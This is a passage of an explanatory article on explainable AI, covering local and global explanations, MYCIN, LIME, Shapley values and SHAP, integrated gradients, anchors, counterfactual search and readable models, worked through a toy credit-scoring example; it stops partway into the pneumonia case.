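# Explainable AI: explanations on request, descriptions of whole models, and what they do for safety, fairness and reliance

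## What an explanation of an AI system is, and what it is supposed to achieve

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research that aims to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. An explanation may be a sentence in a letter from a bank, a heatmap laid over a medical scan, or a document that tells a hospital how a diagnostic program works and where it fails. The research began in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. It revived in the 2010s, by which time machine learning models, which nobody wrote by hand, were in use in medicine, lending and the courts.

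A learned model can be accurate and still opaque because training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, only to make its outputs match a large set of known answers. Nothing in this procedure makes the parameters correspond to reasons a person would recognise. In a deep neural network, a vast number of parameters act together through many layers, and the effect of one input depends on the values of the other inputs. According to *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the resulting model is often incomprehensible even to experts. Testing shows how often the outputs are right but doesn't explain them, and Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* that a good average can hide bias and poor performance on particular kinds of input.

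Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that on well-structured data with meaningful inputs, models simple enough to read can match opaque ones in accuracy. Developers often choose the opaque model anyway, because it does better on the data they have, needs less manual preparation or is available ready-made.

### A credit model small enough to read

A hypothetical lender's model uses two yes/no facts about an applicant, good income (I) and high debt (D). Each is true of half of all applicants, independently of the other, so each row below covers a quarter of them. The lender approves any applicant who scores 45 or more.

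| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | Approved |
| Good income only | 70 | Approved |
| High debt only | 20 | Refused |
| Both | 30 | Refused |

Even this small model has features that are easy to miss. Good income adds 20 points for an applicant without high debt but only 10 for an applicant with high debt, so how much income counts depends on debt. Income also never changes a decision, because applicants without high debt pass with either 50 or 70 points, and those with high debt fail with either 20 or 30. The lender in effect approves everyone who does not have high debt. Anyone can check this by reading the table's four rows. With thirty yes/no inputs, the table would have more than a billion rows, and a neural network does not store its rule as a table.

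### Scope and delivery

There is no agreed definition of an explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and settles on a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding of the matter at hand, in a given context and for a given goal. This covers facts about training data and error rates as well as accounts of a model's inner logic, and most practical work needs that breadth.

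The scope of an explanation is how much of the model's behaviour it covers. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a decision to refuse one applicant. A global explanation, or model description, covers how the model behaves across all its inputs, or how its makers built it, tested it and meant it to be used. Beaudouin and colleagues compare a global explanation to a user's manual. In its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly distinguishes the reasons for a particular outcome from how an organisation designed and governed the system.

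Delivery is separate from scope. It concerns when the explanation reaches the person and who initiates it. A system can give an explanation on request, attach one automatically to every output, or supply one before the person starts using the model. Any scope can be combined with any form of delivery, as the lender example shows. People tend to conflate the two because a description of a whole model sounds like something to read beforehand, and an account of one decision sounds like the reply to a complaint.

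| | On request | With every output | Up front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | A refused applicant asks why and gets her reasons | Every refusal letter names the main reason | Loan officers study explained sample decisions in training |
| Global | An officer clicks a link to the full score table | The score table appears beneath every score | Officers read the score table before their first case |

MYCIN, the first system known for explanations on request, already covered both scopes. This 1970s Stanford program advised physicians on infections by applying several hundred rules. Its explanations started as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by project members, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a RULE command that displayed, in programming code, the rule behind the question the program had just asked. The group saw that showing the rule in English would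 partly justify the question to a physician. Over the next two years, up to 1975, Randall Davis turned RULE into a WHY command and added a HOW command.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply. Three findings about the organism already hold, and if the infection also came from outside the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) for a certain family of bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN gives the reason it needs to identify the family. HOW shows the grounds for one of the findings, which is sometimes just that the physician entered it earlier. These explanations are all local. But a physician could also ask, without referring to any patient,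 how MYCIN decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas*, and get a summary of the evidence that the relevant rules use. This is a global explanation of one part of the system, also given on request. MYCIN printed some local information without being asked, in the form of intermediate conclusions.

Local explanations, which each cover a single output, can help people judge a whole model before it is put to use. The best-known example is an experiment that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, which is included in Stumpf's lecture slides, *Explainable AI*. Graduate students who had studied machine learning looked at the outputs of a classifier that told huskies from wolves, and judged whether it would work in the real world. They then saw the same images again, along with the parts that had driven each output. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of the 27 students to 3,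 and the number who named snow in the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Whether to show explanations automatically or on request depends partly on the effort involved. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a literature review, found that most systems show the explanation automatically with the decision, though users of drawing tools preferred to ask, and users of self-driving cars needed prompt explanations without asking. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) leans towards a button for requesting explanations, because ordinary users mostly want one when something has gone wrong, while experts who monitor a system may want one with every output. *Explanations from intelligent systems*, an older review by Gregor and Benbasat, likewise reports that people look for explanations when they notice an anomaly, and also when they want to learn or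 lack a particular piece of knowledge. It adds that people do without an explanation if getting it takes too much work. Local explanations on request also require the organisation to keep a record of each decision in case someone asks, and Beaudouin and colleagues observe that such logs are hard to reconcile with privacy rules that call for early deletion.

### Where explanations come from

Two further distinctions concern the technique, and both are independent of scope and delivery. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its rule directly, as with the lender's four rows or a short decision tree. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. Model-agnostic procedures need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any model, including one that a vendor keeps secret. Model-specific procedures use the internals of one type of model. *Methods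 Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook, classifies shuffling the values of one input to see how much it matters as model-agnostic, and studying the features a neural network has learned as model-specific.

Innani, You and colleagues (2026) treat these distinctions and scope as independent axes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of AI that reads tissue slides. In practice, some combinations are more common than others, and most methods in pathology are post-hoc, model-specific and local. The labels are also not exclusive, since hybrid methods can carry several at once (*GFGE*, 2026). Self-explanations, in which a language model gives its own account in words of why it produced an answer, are hard to classify.

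### Who asks, and what they ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM to find out what people want to know about AI systems, and assembled a bank of users' questions in *Questioning the AI*. Most of these questions make sense even for the toy lender, for example when an applicant with good income and high debt scores 30.

- *Why was I refused?* Because of the high debt. With the same income and no high debt the score would be 70.
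- *Why was I not approved, when my neighbour was?* The neighbour does not have high debt.
- *How could I get approved?* By bringing the debt down.
- *What if I lost my good income?* The score would drop to 20, and the decision would stay the same.
- *How does the model decide in general?* It approves applicants without high debt.

Different kinds of explanation suit different questions. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output, which answers "why". A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, which answers "how could I get approved". Neither helps much with the bank's remaining questions about the training data, the model's performance and what its outputs are good for, which call for a model description.

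People who ask for explanations differ in what they know and what they want. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into four groups. Developers want to find and fix faults. Users, such as doctors and loan officers, have a decision to make and know their own field but little about machine learning. Auditors check fairness, robustness and compliance with rules. Decision subjects, such as patients and loan applicants, want to understand or contest the decisions made about them, and they usually know the least about the system and have the most at stake. ISO (2025) similarly frames its technical specification on explainability around stakeholders' objectives.

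Dhar and colleagues match global explanations to developers and auditors, and local ones to users and decision subjects. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the same person's needs change over time. Liao and Varshney give the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk model when she starts using it, and later wants the reasons for a particular patient's score.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and a convincing explanation can be unfaithful. Innani and colleagues check separately whether an explanation is faithful and whether it is convincing. Researchers cover a highlighted patch of tissue and run the model again to see whether the patch drove the prediction, and they ask a pathologist whether the explanation makes medical sense. Pathologists rate a heatmap poorly if it highlights the edge of the slide, but if it is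 faithful, it may be the most useful heatmap of all because it shows that the model relies on an artefact.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on which output it claims to explain. Suppose an applicant with high debt and no good income scores 20 and is told that the lender refused her because of her income. This is partly true as an explanation of her score, since a good income would have added 10 points, but false as an explanation of the refusal, since the lender would still have refused her at 30.

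There was little risk that MYCIN's explanations would misstate its reasoning, since it printed the rules it was applying. But it lacked the medical knowledge behind those rules, so it could not explain why a rule was sound. Misstatement is an inherent risk of post-hoc explanations because most of them approximate the model. Liao and Varshney acknowledge that an approximation will miss some cases and may misstate what the model computed.

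### Three claims for explanation

The MYCIN group gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Today, people mostly argue that explanations will bring safety, fairness and better reliance. Each of these claims becomes testable once it includes a specific comparison, and each depends on a series of steps, any of which can fail.

The safety claim is that people who have explanations catch more of a system's dangerous faults than people who have only its outputs and test results. For this to happen, the explanation must be faithful enough to expose the fault, somebody must recognise what it shows, and that person must be able to repair the model, restrict its use or overrule it. The husky experiment supports little more than the second step, that people can recognise a fault from an explanation. It had no comparison group, its subjects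 had training in machine learning, and a picture could make the fault obvious. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology rated performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability as only recommended. On that view, a good clinical trial can establish safety without an explanation of each prediction.

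The fairness claim is that decisions are fairer, by a standard fixed in advance, when they come with explanations. For this to happen, the explanation would have to reveal that a wrong fact, or an improper factor such as race or a proxy for it, affected the outcome. Someone would then have to recognise the unfairness and have a way to object, and the organisation would have to correct the decision or the model. Even an accurate explanation may not reveal an improper factor. Dhar and colleagues imagine a hospital model that counts earlier admissions towards a patient's risk. An attribution would show the effect of those admissions, but not that they may track poverty. Some uses of explanations also have no bearing on fairness. The ICO's guidance lists two purposes for giving reasons: helping people challenge a decision and helping them change their behaviour. An applicant who pays off her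 debt may then get a loan, but this doesn't make the lender's rule any fairer. Whether people feel fairly treated is another outcome, which has to be measured separately.

Explanations are supposed to reduce both overreliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *What explainable AI is, why it matters* makes the weaker claim that users who grasp a system's logic are more likely to follow its recommendations, which is an improvement only when those recommendations are right.

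An explanation can improve a user's results without making her better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and a user follows it 70 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong. She accepts 56 correct answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, so she is right in 62 cases. If an explanation only makes the advice more persuasive, so that she follows 90 percent of it whether it is right or wrong, she is right in 74 cases. Underreliance (rejecting correct answers) falls from 24 cases to 8, while overreliance (accepting wrong ones) rises from 14 to 18. She would be right in 80 cases if she accepted every answer.

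Appropriate reliance requires an explanation that helps the user tell good outputs from bad ones, and a user who reads it, notices the difference and acts on it. An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping in this way. If a lender's model refuses applicants because of high debt, a loan officer who reads "high debt" on every refusal has a faithful explanation, but it is the same for an applicant who would have defaulted and one who would have repaid. To tell them apart, the officer needs information that the model lacks, such as that the debt is a bridging loan due to be cleared next month.

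## Explanations of a single decision: how they are computed

An applicant with good income and high debt scores 30 with the hypothetical lender, 15 points short of approval. The score table already shows why, so readers can use it to check the explanation each method gives. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2016 and 2019 for models that have no readable table.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The method relies on the assumption that a model too complicated to describe as a whole behaves simply near a single input. The procedure has five steps.

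1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off. Words disappear and patches turn grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

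In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model under study, z runs over the altered copies, π(z) is the weight of a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

For the applicant, switching income and debt on and off produces the four rows of the score table. No linear model fits all four, because the effect of income depends on debt. If a row's weight halves with each change to her profile, the best fit gives +13.3 for income and −36.7 for debt. If the weight falls to a tenth instead, the fit gives +10.9 and −39.1, close to the 10 and 40 points by which her score would move if only income or only debt changed. The lender's model is the same in both cases, and the results differ because the person running LIME chose a different definition of "nearby".

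Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 percent of held-out messages. The explanation of one prediction gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern specific to that dataset.

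Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged two limits of LIME. The parts of the input chosen for the explanation may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no patch of the picture explains the label. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit is faithful. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on uncertainty in LIME, adds that the fitting process is also uncertain because it depends on a sample.

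### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values divide credit among the inputs without using closeness weights. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. In an explanation, the inputs are the partners, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for this person and some starting value. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the output. That change depends on which inputs were added earlier, so the calculation averages it over every possible order.

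The natural starting value for the lender is the average score, 42.5. Applicants with good income average 50 points, and those with high debt average 25. The applicant scores 30. Two inputs can be taken in only two orders.

| Order of joining | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 42.5 to 50: +7.5 | 50 to 30: −20 |
| Debt, then income | 25 to 30: +5 | 42.5 to 25: −17.5 |
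| Average | +6.25 | −18.75 |

The two shares add up to −12.5, the distance from 42.5 to 30. For n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i in a random order.

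Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole gap, inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal shares, an input that never makes a difference gets zero, and if two models are added together, so are their shares. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the idea into mainstream machine learning under the name SHAP. They noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce a starting value plus one number per input. Among explanations of this form, they argued, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers add up to the model's output (local accuracy), a missing input gets zero (missingness), and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more (consistency). LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. In the fit with halved weights above,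 for example, the applicant's score comes out as 31.1 instead of 30. Lundberg and Lee based their uniqueness claim on older results from game theory, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) points out that they did not prove it.

The applicant's good income has a share of +6.25, although income never changes this model's decisions, because the share explains her score and not the refusal. If the same calculation is applied to the decision, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, income gets 0 and high debt gets −0.5.

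A Shapley value also doesn't measure the effect of changing an input. Debt has a Shapley value of −18.75, but the applicant's score would rise by 40 without high debt.

#### The choice of baseline

The formula gives a unique answer only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be missing. One option is to compare the applicant with a single reference person, the baseline. Her shares are +15 for income and −35 for debt if the baseline is an applicant with neither good income nor high debt, who scores 50. They are 0 and −40 if the baseline is an applicant with good income only, who scores 70. Both results are correct, but they answer different comparisons. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that averaging over single baselines gives the shares for a whole reference population. Her income shares against the lender's four possible baselines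 are 15, 0, 10 and 0 points, which average 6.25.

Correlated inputs raise a harder problem. Suppose that half of applicants still have good income and half have high debt, but that 80 percent of those with good income have low debt and 80 percent of the rest have high debt. To compute the expected decision when only income is known, one can fill in the missing debt from all applicants (the interventional version) or only from applicants with good income (the conditional version). The interventional share of income in the refusal is still 0. The conditional share is +0.15, even though the decision rule ignores income, because learning that someone has good income raises the expected approval rate from 50 to 80 percent.

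Specialists disagree about which version to use, according to Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the choice depend on the application. For a refusal letter, the interventional version seems better, because the letter should describe what the lender's model did with the applicant's data. The conditional version is also highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive shares, according to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version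 but suggested assuming independent inputs to simplify the calculation, which gives the interventional version.

#### Why SHAP approximates

The number of sets doubles with every additional input. According to Sarpong and Commey, exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's remedy for arbitrary models, Kernel SHAP, follows LIME's procedure but replaces its closeness weights with weights that make the regression return Shapley values. It gives infinite weight to the cases with no inputs known and all inputs known, so the fit must match the model's output in both. For the applicant, these outputs are 42.5 and 30, so the contributions must add up to −12.5. The other two cases, each with one input known, give +7.5 for income and −17.5 for debt, which add up to −10. Splitting the remaining −2.5 equally gives +6.25 and −18.75. With many inputs, Kernel SHAP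 uses only a sample of the sets, so its answer is an estimate.

TreeSHAP, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), is a faster method for models made of decision trees, which are common in lending. It uses the trees' branching structure to compute the shares exactly, and its running time grows with the size of the trees rather than the number of possible sets.

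### Gradient methods for images and text

A small photograph of 100 by 100 pixels gives a model 10,000 inputs, so even a sampled Shapley calculation takes a lot of computation. For neural networks, it takes less computation to find the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. This requires a single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training. The gradients can be laid over the picture as a saliency map, with one value per pixel.

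Saliency maps can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ and collects the gradients along the straight line to the actual input x:

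IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the sum is 1, which is the full output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. In practice, a program approximates the integral in 20 to 300 steps.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can assign credit differently even when they use the same baseline. If a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that is 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

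For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, and for text it is zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates that with a black baseline, black pixels can never count as important, because they do not differ from the baseline. To fix this, it proposes expected gradients, a method that averages over many baselines drawn from the data.

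Grad-CAM produces a coarser picture. Image networks compute layers of feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, weights each map by the average gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that map, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part. It then stretches the result to the size of the image, giving a heatmap of regions. Any heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which property of the region mattered, such as its shape, texture or brightness.

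In language models and other transformers, attention weights control how much each word draws on the others. They are a readily available but doubtful explanation of a prediction, because quite different attention patterns can lead to nearly the same one. Sarpong and Commey name two standard alternatives. Attention rollout combines the weights across all layers, while a form of relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and preserves the total.

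In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) used DeepLIFT, a method related to integrated gradients, on two networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Both were right about 87 percent of the time. In one, age, gender and ethnicity had almost no importance, and the ventilator settings and the depth of the patient's breaths mattered more, as they would for a clinician. In the other, age and gender had more influence. McDermid and colleagues warn that this does not make the first network less biased, since ignoring such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias. But the explanations let a regulator ask about a difference that the accuracy figures don't show.

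### Anchors

None of the attributions so far indicates how far it applies. For example, the word "not" may have a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader may wrongly assume the same for "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaces the weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of the case being explained, that almost guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Its precision is how often the model gives the same output on randomly altered cases that meet the conditions, and the paper requires at least 95 percent. Its coverage is the share of all altered cases that meet the conditions. Of two rules with enough precision, the one with more coverage is better.

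The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. For the refused applicant, the empty rule has a precision of 50 percent, because the lender refuses half of all applicants. Adding "good income" leaves the precision at 50 percent. Adding "high debt" instead raises it to 100 percent, and the search stops with the rule "if high debt, then refused", which covers half of all applicants. The method has found the lender's actual decision rule, which does not use income.

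With real models, the program can only estimate precision, which it does by running the model on samples. It uses most of its samples on the candidate rules that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps sampling until confidence in the result is high enough. For a model of 400 decision trees trained on data from Lending Club, an online lender, one anchor predicted a bad loan whenever the applicant's FICO score, a common American credit score, was 649 or less. Another predicted a good loan when the score was between 649 and 699 and the loan amount was between $5,400 and $10,000.

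Anchors are of little use for cases close to the model's decision boundary, where a rule may need many conditions. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that continuous inputs such as income must first be divided into bands, which creates arbitrary thresholds, and that sometimes no rule reaches the required precision. An anchor also doesn't show how much each condition contributes or how the applicant could get a different result.

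### Counterfactual search

A refused applicant often wants to know what would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe how the outcome would differ if some inputs changed and everything else stayed the same. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. A hypothetical lender that scores applicants could say "with low debt you would have scored 70". Wachter and colleagues argue that such statements help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one, without the lender having to reveal how its model works.

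To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and looks for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the penalty for missing the desired output y′. The second, d, is the distance between x′ and the person's actual data x. The program raises λ step by step until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance by adding up the changes to all inputs, each divided by how much that input typically varies. This favours changes to a few inputs, which are easier to communicate.

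The advice a person gets can depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the distance treated a grade point and an exam point as equally large, the search raised the grade average to 8.4, far above the top of the scale, and the exam score to 20.6. When the distance was adjusted for how much each input varies, the search proposed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

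Both answers reach the target, and a decision can generally have many valid counterfactuals. In a model with several inputs, several combinations of input changes will usually cross the decision boundary, and searches that start from different points will find different ones. Even the toy lender has two, since the applicant would also be approved, with 50 points, if she had low debt and no good income. The definition allows this counterfactual, although nobody would advise her to give up her income. Some inputs, such as age, are also impossible to change on purpose.

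Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, respond by offering several counterfactuals, from which a user can pick the most practical. Their program, DiCE, searches for a set and favors counterfactuals that reach the desired outcome, lie close to the original and differ from one another. The search does not always succeed. In tests reported in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), every counterfactual DiCE produced for two sets of credit data changed the prediction, but for hospital triage data the share that did ranged from 68 to 99 percent across five settings.

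A counterfactual describes only part of a model's behaviour. The statement about low debt leaves out that income also affects the score. When the search on the law school network had to keep race to one of the dataset's two values, it changed the Black students' race to white, which is evidence that race influenced their predictions. It left the white students' race unchanged, though the network was the same. A counterfactual that does not mention race therefore cannot show that race was irrelevant.

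The phrase "everything else unchanged" is another weak point, because it describes the model and may not hold in the world. An applicant who takes a second job to pay off her debt may also change her hours, her employment record and other inputs that a real lender uses. In images, the same search tends to find changes too small for a person to see. Wachter and colleagues note that these are the same as adversarial perturbations, the tiny alterations that fool image classifiers.

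### Similar cases

An explanation can show the person similar cases. For the applicant, one with the same outcome is someone with high debt and no good income, who was refused with 20 points. One with the opposite outcome is someone with a good income and low debt, who was approved with 70. Together, the two cases suggest that the applicant was refused because of debt.

The cases can be real records or artificial ones. *Designing for Complementarity* (2024) describes a healthcare prototype that uses DiCE to generate counterexamples and similar cases. It finds counterexamples by searching for the smallest changes to the input that alter the model's output, and similar cases by restricting the same search to examples that keep the output. Real records show what happened to somebody, including whether the model was right, but they may expose other people's data.

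Influential cases are the training examples that most affected a prediction. The direct way to find them is to delete an example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. McDermid and colleagues consider this impractical for large datasets, where mathematical approximations replace it. They also think influential cases are more useful to developers than to the people receiving decisions. With any explanation by example, the reader has to work out which shared features mattered.

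### Costs and current use

Whether an organisation can use a method often depends on what access the method requires, because the buyer of a vendor's model may not be able to see its gradients or training data.

| Method | Access to the model | Work for one explanation | Data and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | Often thousands of runs | How to switch parts off; what counts as close |
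| Kernel SHAP | Inputs and outputs | Several runs for every sampled set of inputs | Baseline or reference population |
| TreeSHAP | The trees | One calculation over the trees | Which version of a missing input |
| Saliency, Grad-CAM | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass | Which layer, for Grad-CAM |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 passes | Baseline |
| Anchors | Inputs and outputs | Runs until the precision is certain enough | Cases to sample from; bands for continuous inputs |
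| Counterfactual search | Inputs and outputs; gradients speed it up | One run or more per step | Distance; which inputs may change |
| Influential cases | Training data and procedure | One retraining per deleted case, or an approximation | None beyond the training data |

Run times depend heavily on the model. In 2016, LIME with 5,000 altered copies of the input took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one decision by a model of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

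The founding methods are still the ones in use in 2025 and 2026. Sarpong and Commey, writing in July 2026, call Kernel SHAP the default for arbitrary models and integrated gradients the most widely used method of its family. They treat Anchors mostly as a point of comparison for other methods, though *MAnchors* (2025) speeds it up by reusing rules from earlier cases. Among counterfactual methods, *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes DiCE alongside CFNOW, a newer program that first finds any change that alters the output and then improves on it. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) also starts from DiCE. Newer work mostly adjusts these methods. *DiCE-Extended* (2025), for instance, aims to make the counterfactuals more robust. Proofs and tests separately address how accurate the methods are.

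### Asking through a dashboard or a chat

Each method answers a different question, so some interfaces offer several and let the person choose. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built such a dashboard for loan decisions based on eleven facts about an applicant, with one method per tab. The questions these methods answer are shortened below, each with the answer it would get for the applicant with good income and high debt.

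| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which features mattered most here? | SHAP | Income +6.25, debt −18.75 |
| What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | MACE, a counterfactual search | Low debt |
| What would happen with different inputs? | What-If tool, which reruns the model on an edited profile | Without good income: 20, refused |
| Which steps led to the prediction? | Path through a decision tree | High debt, so refused |
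| How does one feature count in general? | Partial dependence plot, a global method | Average score of 25 with high debt, 60 without |

He and colleagues also made the same five methods available through a chat. In the simpler version, the user picks a topic and then a question from buttons, and a fixed script returns the matching explanation. In the other version, the user types freely, and the language model GPT-4 chooses a method that fits the question, runs it and puts the result into words. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) similarly uses a language model to turn a set of DiCE's counterfactuals into an explanation that a layperson can follow. Both designs differ from a language model's account of its own answers because the evidence comes from a separate calculation on the loan or income model. But the language model can introduce errors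 when it words the result. For example, it could wrongly present income's +6.25 as help towards approval.

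## Descriptions of a whole model: how they are made

Anyone who has the lender's score table can work out every decision the lender will make, so the table is a complete description of the model's behaviour. Few models in use fit in a table. Developers of the rest can restrict a model to a form that people can read, summarise an opaque model from its outputs, document how they built and tested a model, or study its internal parts.

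### Models that people can read

The simplest readable models are scoring systems, in which the user adds up a few whole-number points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of leaving prison. It gives up to two points for the number of earlier arrests, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 percent, and a total of 4 means 95.3 percent. Physicians have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM produced this one from data.

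Decision trees and rule lists ask yes/no questions in order. The lender's decisions need only one question, whether the applicant has high debt. Rudin's example has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. To find this list, a program called CORELS minimised

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

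With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 percent of the training cases. Older methods add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions when five would work as well. CORELS uses mathematical proofs to skip most of the possible lists, and it found the best list for its Florida dataset in under a minute.

Generalized additive models, or GAMs, allow curves as well as points:

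g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve learned from data that gives one input's contribution at each of its values. The optional last sum adds the contributions of selected pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. A model with such pairs is called a GA²M, and the best-known software for training one is the explainable boosting machine.

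A model without terms for pairs of features can't exactly reproduce the lender's scores, because good income adds 20 points for some applicants and 10 for others. The best additive fit starts from 42.5 and adds or subtracts 7.5 points for income and 17.5 for debt. Each of its scores is off by 2.5 points, but all its decisions are still correct. Adding a term for income and debt together makes the scores exact.

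### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.

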